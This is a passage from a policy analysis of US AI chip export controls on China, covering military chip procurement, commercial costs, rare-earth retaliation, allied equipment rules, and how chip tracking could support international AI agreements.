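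Heavy use takes more chips. Cunningham's estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro imply that each Huawei chip processes 200 to 300 million tokens a day. If an H200 had a similar rate, four could process roughly a billion tokens a day, or 100,000 queries of 10,000 tokens each. (The actual number would probably be lower, because the 64 GB of spare memory limits how many queries they can process at once.) Ten million such queries a day would take about 400 chips.

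Controls have more effect at that scale, since it is harder to buy 400 chips unnoticed than four. But 400 is only 4 per cent of the roughly 10,000 H200s that several Chinese internet companies have each received, so a general shortage would not stop an army with priority access to the country's chips from getting 400.

Training a new frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips for months, and the experiments beforehand also need chips. McFaul and Bresnick write that, to their knowledge, commercial developers, not the government, make China's most capable models. The PLA can get priority over other users of an existing model, but priority doesn't help it get a model that no Chinese company has trained yet.

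### What the PLA has tried to buy

CSET's *Silicon Twist* (2022) examined 66,000 purchase records from PLA units and state-owned defence companies, all from 2020, before the chip rules existed. It found 24 contracts for 97 AI chips, nearly all of them American designs, and no orders for high-end Chinese ones.

CSET doubted that the United States could keep chips from particular buyers in China, partly because the PLA also buys finished AI systems from universities and private companies. It suggested controls based on a chip's technical features, and BIS adopted technical thresholds in October 2022. But CSET also warned that an embargo on all of China would alienate US partners and endanger the US chip industry.

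A later study, WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), covers more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. WireScreen is a company that sells data on Chinese businesses. More than 540 records named a specific chip model. The A100 appeared in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. Some of the A100 records may predate the ban on that chip.

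WireScreen describes the PLA as acquiring the chips, but The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* treats the 540 cases as requests. A unit can ask for an H100 and never get one, so the requests are better evidence of demand than of supply.

In the largest contract WireScreen found, the blacklisted National University of Defense Technology ordered a cluster of 474 machines for about $55 million. That is about $116,000 per machine, less than half the price of a server with eight H100s in Megaspeed's records, so the machines probably had fewer or weaker chips. The PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force agreed to buy 20 million yuan of GPU time from Paratera, a Chinese cloud company. A supplier to another institution charged 10 yuan per chip-hour for H800s. At that price, 20 million yuan would rent about 230 chips for a year, enough for about a thirty-fifth of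 the computing in a training run of 10^26 operations.

Most of the other known purchases are much smaller. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for 16 H100s. Harbin Institute of Technology and Beihang University, both with military ties, bought servers with eight and four A100s, according to Techzine's *Supermicro servers in the hands of Chinese universities*. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* finds that the contracts Nvidia's Chinese partners won from blacklisted or military-affiliated bodies averaged about 1.7 million yuan. That is roughly the price of four H200s, and not every contract included Nvidia products.

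*Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), by the Washington non-profit research group C4ADS, counts at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. C4ADS says the buyers used their academic status to hide military and intelligence ties. But its examples include an AI platform for a hospital, so the total is not a count of military chips.

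In November 2026, CNN reported that at least six blacklisted Chinese universities had bought restricted Nvidia chips in recent years. Two with military ties had done so in the last few months, according to Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026). Baptista reviewed 26 records for Reuters and found that Northwestern Polytechnical had bought two H200s. The university has been on the Entity List since 2001, yet a little-known local company sold it the chips. The university does missile research, but the chips went to its management school, which may not work on missiles.

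The rented H200s are a little more worrying because a cybersecurity school used them to adapt and train AI models. The records contain little information about where the servers were. The servers may have been smuggled into China, or the supplier may have been reselling access to a data centre abroad.

Public records probably miss much of the PLA's buying. Classified purchases don't appear in them, and some buyers disguise what they want. WireScreen found military units asking for Nvidia chips inside Chinese-brand servers. Several universities asked for "domestic chips" with 141 GB of memory, which only the H200 offered, according to Live in the Future's summary of a study by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute. But some of the chips in military hands may have been legal when they arrived. Reuters, in an investigation carried by TechCentral, could not determine whether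 the PLA and its affiliates had stockpiled theirs before the controls.

WireScreen also found failed tenders, supplier shortages and higher costs. This is the best public evidence that the controls have hindered the PLA, though it doesn't show that any unit had to give up a weapon or an operation because it lacked chips.

### Does the army get chips first?

Nvidia says the Chinese military doesn't depend on its products. Jensen Huang has said the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk. In January 2026 the company said China had "more than enough domestic chips" for its military, with millions left over, according to The Standard's *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*.

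The procurement records contradict Huang if he meant that the PLA doesn't want Nvidia's chips. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of PLA requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, although many tenders also required domestic technology. The claim about millions of spare chips also looks wrong, because Chinese companies are short of good chips and Bresnick cites a report that Huawei will make only 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026.

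But Nvidia may be right that China has enough chips for its military. Suppose China has a million AI chips and the PLA needs 10,000. If the controls halved that total, China would still have 50 chips for every one the PLA needs, and the shortage would fall on chatbots and online shops. An opinion piece in Fortune (2025) argues that China will absorb higher upfront costs, especially for military and strategic AI.

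The PLA's public tenders don't look like those of an army with first call on the best chips, even though it is reasonable to expect a government to put its army first. WireScreen found PLA buyers dealing with shell companies, including suppliers that had switched from food trading to GPU distribution in a day. Perhaps Beijing's priority applies mainly to Chinese chips, or perhaps the most important projects get theirs through secret channels and only the rest have to advertise, but the records don't show which.

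### Civilian models and hacking

Defenders of the controls reasonably answer the point about priority by noting that the PLA uses models that civilian companies train. A shortage that slows those companies therefore also slows the PLA, however few chips it needs itself. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* argues more broadly that AI increasingly shapes military power and that access to compute largely determines how fast AI improves.

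There is plenty of evidence that the PLA wants civilian models. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports that over six months in 2025, the military sought tools based on DeepSeek's models in dozens of procurement documents. McFaul and Bresnick describe requests to use DeepSeek for controlling groups of unmanned vehicles and for propaganda. CSET found that research institutions without well-documented defence links win contracts to supply the PLA with AI, which makes it harder to identify military suppliers in advance.

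According to the House Select Committee on China's statement *Moolenaar* (2026), its chair, John Moolenaar, wrote to the commerce secretary in January 2026 that Nvidia had given DeepSeek technical support and that the PLA had later acquired DeepSeek's technology. Checking the customer would not have solved the problem. The Standard reports that Moolenaar also acknowledged there was no public sign of military use when Nvidia gave that help in 2024.

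The strongest argument for limiting China's total compute is that AI helps with hacking. The best American models were far better at hacking than Kimi K3 in government tests, so the American lead includes a skill that militaries want, including the PLA. In March 2025, a PLA unit in Anhui province sought a training ground for cyber operations that would use DeepSeek and other large models for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration."

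Having more chips to run a model also helps with hacking. Suppose an AI agent uses 10 million tokens to search one program for flaws. An attacker searching 10,000 programs would need 100 billion tokens. At the rate estimated for DeepSeek's chips, 400 chips could process that many in a day, but four chips would need more than three months, and defenders might fix many of the flaws in the meantime.

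It is less certain that chips explain the American lead, because Moonshot may have worked less on hacking. Not every cyber operation needs a frontier model, either. In January 2024 a unit of the PLA's Cyberspace Force sought A100-class servers that could run hashcat, a password-cracking program. Password cracking isn't AI, and the work can be divided among many cheap gaming cards.

The claim that frontier models will greatly speed up weapons research is still mostly a forecast. The PLA laboratory that wanted 16 H100s planned to use DeepSeek and Qwen models for work on electromagnetic and infrared modelling, which probably concerns how well radar and heat sensors can detect an object. No public evidence shows whether the models helped.

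### Adoption may matter more than chips

A military needs more than chips and a model to make AI useful. Many of the PLA's requests concern detecting ships and submarines. To find American submarines with AI, it also needs sensors in the right places, a reliable link to its ships, commanders who know when to trust the result, and good recordings of the submarines, which are missing and which more chips won't supply.

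The PLA's officers are another limit. Bresnick describes the officer corps as weak and inexperienced, and says Chinese strategists worry that it might not keep up with a fast-moving conflict. The PLA hopes AI will make up for this. It might, but inexperienced officers may also be worse at spotting a bad recommendation. Probasco and colleagues warn that relying too much on such systems could lead to miscalculation and escalation.

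Nobody outside China has published a measurement of how much AI has improved the PLA's performance. Probasco and colleagues could see what the PLA asked for, but not whether the suppliers delivered something that worked. They found no requests for major weapons systems, and many of the projects had small budgets and were probably trials. The documents are no longer online, and the researchers don't cite individual ones, so outsiders have to ask them for the evidence.

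US intelligence agencies believe Xi Jinping has ordered the PLA to be ready for an operation against Taiwan by 2027. Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a more restrained foreign policy, told Nikkei Asia that a new round of controls would not stop technologies on track for that date. "The prime target is probably capabilities that would be ready in 2035," she said. The 2035 date is a forecast, but her point about 2027 is hard to dispute, because the PLA would mostly fight with equipment it has already ordered.

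Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* argues that the case for strict controls depends on how soon superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives. Even a short American lead could be decisive if it is close, but delaying China by several months matters much less if it is decades away. This argument leaves out what AI can already do. A model that can break into a well-defended computer is useful to an army even if superintelligence never arrives.

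Bresnick calls export controls a delaying tactic that gives the Pentagon time, and argues that US forces must use that time to adopt AI. The PLA may be quick to try new systems, since its requests often allow suppliers only three to six months. If Chinese developers matched an American model eight months after its release, and the PLA took another year to put their model into service, the PLA would have AI of that standard 20 months after the American release. If US forces took two years to put the American model into service, they would have it four months after the PLA had its equivalent.

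## What do the controls cost, and do they make the AI race safer?

A control that delays Chinese AI by several months can still be a mistake if it does too much harm or if the United States uses the time poorly. Companies' accounts show some of the commercial cost. China has also retaliated, and the United States has argued with its allies over chipmaking equipment. The benefit is harder to estimate because it depends on what American developers and officials do with their lead.

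### Nvidia's lost sales

The clearest cost figures date from April 2025, when BIS began requiring a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Nvidia (2025) reported that it could not ship $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. Adding the three sums would overstate Nvidia's loss, because the charge largely covers chips that would have produced the lost sales.

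The table shows Nvidia's revenue from customers headquartered in China or Hong Kong. The annual figures come from edgar.tools' *Segment Information* and the half-year figures from Nvidia's report for the period.

| Period | Chinese customers | All customers | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2024 | $12.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 20% |
| Year to January 2025 | $25.0 billion | $130.5 billion | 19% |
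| Year to January 2026 | $19.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 9% |
| Half-year to July 2026 | $12.4 billion | $177.8 billion | 7% |

These totals include gaming cards as well as AI chips, and some of the products went to other countries. (Under Nvidia's older method, which used billing addresses, Chinese revenue for the year to January 2025 was about $17 billion.)

If Chinese customers had kept a 20 per cent share, they would have spent about $41 billion with Nvidia in the half-year to July 2026, $29 billion more than they did. That assumes Nvidia could have supplied the extra chips, but the company said its supply was constrained, so it would have had to divert many of them from other customers. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion, about double that of a year earlier.

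Nvidia no longer counts on AI chip sales to Chinese data centres. Its $130 billion revenue forecast for the fourth quarter of fiscal 2027 assumes none, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

In the longer term, Nvidia risks permanently losing the Chinese market to Chinese competitors. Fortune (2025) reported in August that Nvidia had warned in a stock filing that it could "effectively be foreclosed" from selling computing products to China's data centres. Losing that market would matter more if demand elsewhere fell, because Nvidia would then have spare chips and one fewer large market to sell them in.

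### Has American research suffered?

Lost sales could weaken American chipmakers by leaving them less to spend on research. ITIF, a Washington think tank that wants the controls kept to a minimum, estimates in *Decoupling Risks* (2025) that losing the whole Chinese market would cost American companies about $77 billion in sales in the first year and lead them to cut research spending by about $14 billion. The American chip industry would also support more than 80,000 fewer jobs.

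ITIF calls its scenario hypothetical, and it covers every kind of chip, including memory and the simple chips in cars, so its figures are not estimates of what today's rules cost. In the mildest version, companies lose a tenth of their Chinese sales, which reduces their revenue by about $8 billion and their research spending by a little over $1 billion.

The model assumes that research falls in proportion to sales:

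lost research = 17.7% × lost sales

The formula predicts a research cut of about $1.9 billion from the $10.5 billion of H20 sales that Nvidia lost or expected to lose over two quarters. But Nvidia spent $4.0 billion on research in the quarter when the H20 restriction began, 47 per cent more than a year earlier. The formula is better suited to companies with lower profit margins.

CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined research spending, patent filings and earnings calls since 2017 at 30 leading chip companies in the United States and allied countries, and found no substantial evidence that the controls had harmed innovation. That is reassuring about the first few years, but the AI boom raised many of these companies' revenues over the same period and could have hidden some harm.

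### China's controls on rare earths

China has retaliated against American companies and restricted its own exports. In September 2025 its competition regulator ruled that Nvidia had broken the conditions attached to a 2020 acquisition. According to the Congressional Research Service, those conditions require Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its GPUs, and the regulator accused Nvidia of offering them degraded products. Nvidia would struggle to satisfy both that regulator and BIS.

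China's more powerful measure came in October 2025, when it announced new controls on rare earths, metals used in strong magnets for cars, missiles and factory machines. The rules also covered related equipment, superhard materials and battery components. Foreign companies had to tell the Chinese government in detail how they would use the goods. Exports of some items, including rare-earth magnets, then slowed sharply or stopped, which hurt buyers in Japan, South Korea and Europe as well as the United States.

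China's announcement came only a few days after BIS's affiliates rule of 30 September. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2025), BIS applies a 50 per cent ownership test to the combined stakes of listed organisations, so the restrictions would apply to a company owned 30 per cent by one listed firm and 25 per cent by another. The test also covers chains of ownership. If a listed firm owns half of one company, which owns half of another, the restrictions apply to both.

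China's October package included its own affiliates rule, also with a 50 per cent threshold. The resemblance to the BIS rule suggests that Beijing was partly responding to it. But Beijing was also preparing for trade talks and objected to American tariffs, so the chip controls were not the only cause of the dispute.

Under the truce of November 2025, both governments suspended their new rules for a year. The American rule was due to return automatically in November 2026, but BIS extended the pause to 10 January 2027 as part of a longer truce. BIS estimated that companies would file only 245 fewer licence applications during a year's suspension. That figure probably understates the rule's reach, since many exporters would drop a customer with doubtful owners instead of applying for a licence.

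The Trump administration held back other measures for the sake of the talks. BIS added a total of 84 Chinese organisations to the Entity List in March, September and October 2025. The Congressional Research Service says BIS has added no Chinese firms since then, but its report also lists seven additions in November 2026, including several tied to Megaspeed and Alibaba. The statement about Chinese firms may predate those listings or leave out companies based outside China.

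### Who gained leverage?

The truce suggests that China can retaliate against a new American control and cause economic damage within weeks. A car factory has to stop when it runs out of magnets, while a Chinese developer that can't buy better chips can keep using its old ones and fall behind slowly. This gives Beijing an advantage in a short dispute, even if chips matter more over ten years.

China also kept much of its leverage after the truce. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that China was still slowing exports of the covered goods before President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. China has also reportedly pressed the United States to relax controls on high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei badly needs. In October 2026 it added 23 AI technologies, including large models and some chip designs, to its list of prohibited or restricted exports.

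But Beijing has not gained a veto over the controls. BIS still bars sales of Blackwell chips to China, and it restricted rented compute in November 2026, during the truce. The United States seems to have accepted limits on how quickly it adds controls, and it loosened an important one by licensing the H200, but it has kept the policy.

Both countries' leverage should shrink as they use it. Each Chinese restriction gives other countries a reason to mine and process rare earths, and each American restriction gives Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei. But new mines and chip factories take years to build, so neither country can quickly end its dependence on the other.

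### Dutch and Japanese equipment

The United States also has a dispute with its allies over exports of chipmaking machines. Dutch and Japanese companies sell some of the most important ones. Their governments tightened their export rules in 2023 after talks with Washington, but these still differ from American rules.

| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main controls on equipment for China | Broad controls on advanced equipment, with the strictest rules for 16 named organisations | No sales of ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines; licences for its more advanced deep ultraviolet ones | Licences for 23 types of technology since 2023, with more items added in 2025 |
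| Public list of restricted Chinese buyers | Yes, the Entity List | No | No equivalent, but Japan lists some organisations of potential concern |
| Second licence for re-export | Yes | Generally no | Generally no |

Deep ultraviolet machines are the older type of printing tool that SMIC uses to make Huawei's processors. The Dutch rules also require ASML to seek a licence before it repairs, updates or supplies parts for some machines it has already sold to China. Without maintenance, these complicated machines eventually stop working. However, the Netherlands can still grant these licences, and it still allows sales of older deep ultraviolet models.

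Washington can regulate sales of these machines without an ally's consent. In 2023 BIS removed the minimum share of American parts needed to bring certain advanced lithography machines under US law, and in 2024 it extended US controls to equipment that contains even one American chip. But it exempted countries whose rules are close enough to its own. Withdrawing that exemption would give the United States more control over Dutch and Japanese sales, but it would cause a serious quarrel with two allies.

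According to the Congressional Research Service, a pair of House and Senate bills, H.R. 8170 and S. 4281, would push allied governments to restrict more equipment sales to China or risk US sanctions. The defence bill includes a softened measure of this kind, the MATCH Act. Another pair, H.R. 6875 and S. 4456, would write the main chip rules into law and require a strategy for coordinating with allies.

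Trade figures show why American manufacturers of chipmaking equipment want US allies to further restrict sales to China. Direct US exports of this equipment to China fell from $6.8 billion in 2021 to $2.3 billion in 2025. China's imports of it from all countries rose from $34.7 billion in 2022 to $50.4 billion in 2025, with more coming from Japan and the Netherlands. American companies also ship from plants in other countries, so their losses may be smaller than the fall in direct exports suggests.

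Allies have reasons to resist the controls. Dutch and Japanese manufacturers would lose sales, while much of the benefit would go to American AI developers. China could also cut off an ally's supply of magnets, as it did in 2025. Some companies bargain with Washington. Reuters reported in October 2026 that SK Hynix wanted permission to expand a plant in China as a condition for building a memory factory in the United States.

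### Does a lead buy time for safety?

Some people who worry about AI's dangers support the controls because a lead over China could let American developers slow down. Anthropic's Dario Amodei made this argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wanted to deny autocracies chips and chipmaking equipment for a few years, which would give democracies extra time to build powerful AI more carefully.

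Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies extreme risks from AI, describe a stronger version of this idea in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). They suggest that strong export controls, combined with very strong protection against model theft, might make an international agreement unnecessary in the short term. The US government could then regulate the most advanced developers by itself, without fearing that others would overtake them.

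American AI developers could pause for as long as their lead over China, minus whatever margin the United States wants to keep. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, so if the government wanted to stay at least three months ahead, developers could pause for about four. A pause of several years would require a far longer lead than any test has found, and the controls account for only part of the current lead.

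American companies have recently shown some willingness to use that time for safety. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead. On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit.

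But a lead over China doesn't protect an American company from its American competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI released their best models within weeks of each other in November 2026, so if either slowed down, it would fall behind the other long before a Chinese developer caught up. To spend the full seven months on safety, they would need a law or an agreement among themselves. Without one, a company might use the extra time to try to beat its American rivals, and the controls would do little for safety.

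Washington could also use a lead in negotiations, offering China better chips in return for limits on dangerous training or for access to Chinese data centres. But every chip it hands over shortens the lead, so it can't fully use the same chips both to bargain and to stay ahead. The known deals so far have covered rare earths, trade and a share of chip revenue, and none has included a Chinese commitment on AI safety.

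### Could a lead provoke an attack?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argue that a race for dominance would be unstable. A country that saw a rival nearing control of an overwhelmingly powerful AI would have reason to sabotage the project, first by hacking and perhaps eventually by attacking data centres. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

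The three authors nevertheless want strict controls on AI chips, with governments tracking them much as they track material for nuclear weapons, chiefly to keep the chips from terrorists and rogue states. They think the danger comes from trying to turn a lead into a monopoly. The Trump administration's stated aim of "global dominance" in AI makes it harder for Beijing to believe that Washington would use a lead only to proceed carefully.

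Deterrence by sabotage works only if each side can see enough of the other's AI work to know when to act, and if the sabotage is effective. A government that mistook an ordinary training run for a bid for dominance could start a needless conflict. If deterrence worked, though, it would weaken the case for seeking a long lead, because a country could not safely exploit one.

Taiwan is the most obvious place where the rivalry over chips could lead to war. Critics say the controls make Taiwan's chip factories more valuable to China, which can't legally buy their best products. But China would probably not capture TSMC's plants in working order. The plants need foreign parts, software and engineers, and Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could disable the most advanced machines remotely.

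A better argument is that the controls give China less reason to spare Taiwan's chip factories. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter *Stratechery*, argued in 2025 that destroying the factories would badly hurt a China that depended on their chips, and that cutting China off removes this restraint. The United States depends on those factories for nearly all of Nvidia's best chips, so in a close AI race, losing them could hurt the United States more than China.

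China still has economic reasons not to attack Taiwan. TSMC has made advanced chips for Chinese designers such as Alibaba, and a war would disrupt much more of China's trade than chips. Beijing's claim to Taiwan is also far older than the AI industry, so the controls are unlikely to decide whether it attacks. They might still make a war slightly more likely, and even a small increase would be a serious drawback.

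### Do the controls destroy trust?

Alvin Wang Graylin and Paul Triolo argued in *MIT Technology Review* in January 2025 that a US–China AI arms race could have no winners, and that the two countries should cooperate instead. On this view, Chinese leaders see the denial of chips as a sign that the United States wants to keep their country behind. They then have less reason to believe American warnings about AI, since a proposed limit might be another attempt to hold China back.

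The United States had a similar problem with nuclear weapons. In 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control but let the United States keep its bombs until the inspection system was working. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the plan would have preserved the American advantage. A freeze on AI training today would likewise leave American companies with the best models, and China might demand better access to chips in return for accepting it.

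But countries can reach agreements without much trust. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep suspicion. Leaders who feared a catastrophe might likewise accept inspections of AI data centres. The controls probably make the first talks harder, but lifting them would not by itself persuade either country to let the other's inspectors in.

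### Why an agreement would need to count chips

Barnett, who also works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, outlines a possible agreement. Governments would ban training above a set amount of compute, move large clusters into monitored data centres and track all new AI chips. They would also restrict research that made the limit easier to evade. People could keep using existing models.

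Inspectors can check what the chips in a declared data centre are doing, but not what chips hidden elsewhere are doing. Scher and Thiergart describe a method for checking declared chips called compute accounting. The operator records how it used its chips, and inspectors verify the records, for example by repeating part of the work in a data centre that both governments trust. They then check whether the unexplained chip-hours would be enough for a forbidden training run.

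Suppose the limit were 10^25 operations, a figure that regulatory proposals often cite, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). About 800 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed could complete a training run of that size in a year. To rule out a secret year-long run, inspectors would have to account for all but about 800 of a country's H100s, or the equivalent in other chips. The 140,000 chips in the median smuggling estimate for 2024 could together finish the run in about two days.

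Export controls can help by keeping AI chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to join an agreement. Controls on chipmaking equipment also help keep production in a few factories, where counting new chips is easiest.

The effect of restricting chip sales is less clear. A smuggled H200 may leave no record of its buyer, unlike a licensed one. If the restrictions also lead China to build a separate chip industry, foreign inspectors would have to track production in factories they know little about.

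Renting out chips creates a similar conflict between aims. Barnett recommends selling fewer chips to small buyers and letting them rent remote access instead, because chips in a few large data centres are easier to track. BIS's November 2026 rule makes remote access harder for Chinese companies to get. That may slow their AI development, but it also gives them another reason to acquire chips that the United States can't monitor.

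Export controls also cannot enforce an international limit by themselves, because they restrict who can obtain chips but not what American owners train on them. Al Ramiah and colleagues combine export controls with production limits, a global register of chips and hardware that blocks large training runs. China would also want to verify American compliance, so a tracking system run only by Nvidia or BIS would not be enough.

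### Why the window may close

Better algorithms make hidden chips more dangerous each year, because fewer are needed to train an equally capable model. The table starts with the 800 H100s in the example and shows how many it would take to train such a model in a year-long run in later years, across the range of estimates for algorithmic progress.

| Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | Hidden H100s needed today | After one year | After two years |
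|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 800 | about 270 | about 90 |
| 6 | 800 | about 130 | about 20 |
| 60 | 800 | about 13 | fewer than one |

The smallest numbers are unrealistic, because a few chips might not have enough memory to train the model. But a government that can find every cluster of 800 chips today may have to find clusters of 130 next year, while the number of chips in the world keeps growing. Barnett also warns that distributed training, which joins separate clusters over a network, could let a developer spread one large run across many small sites.

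Some of these changes would be very hard to reverse. Governments might recover hidden chips with enough effort, but they can't make researchers forget a better algorithm or reliably prove that someone has deleted every copy of a dangerous model. Because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, an agreement that came too late would have to control much smaller groups of chips.

Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or when algorithms will have improved too far. Barnett therefore wants governments to start tracking chips before they decide whether to restrict AI. An accurate register would help enforce export controls even if no agreement followed. It would be much harder to create later, after owners had resold chips several times and some records had been lost.
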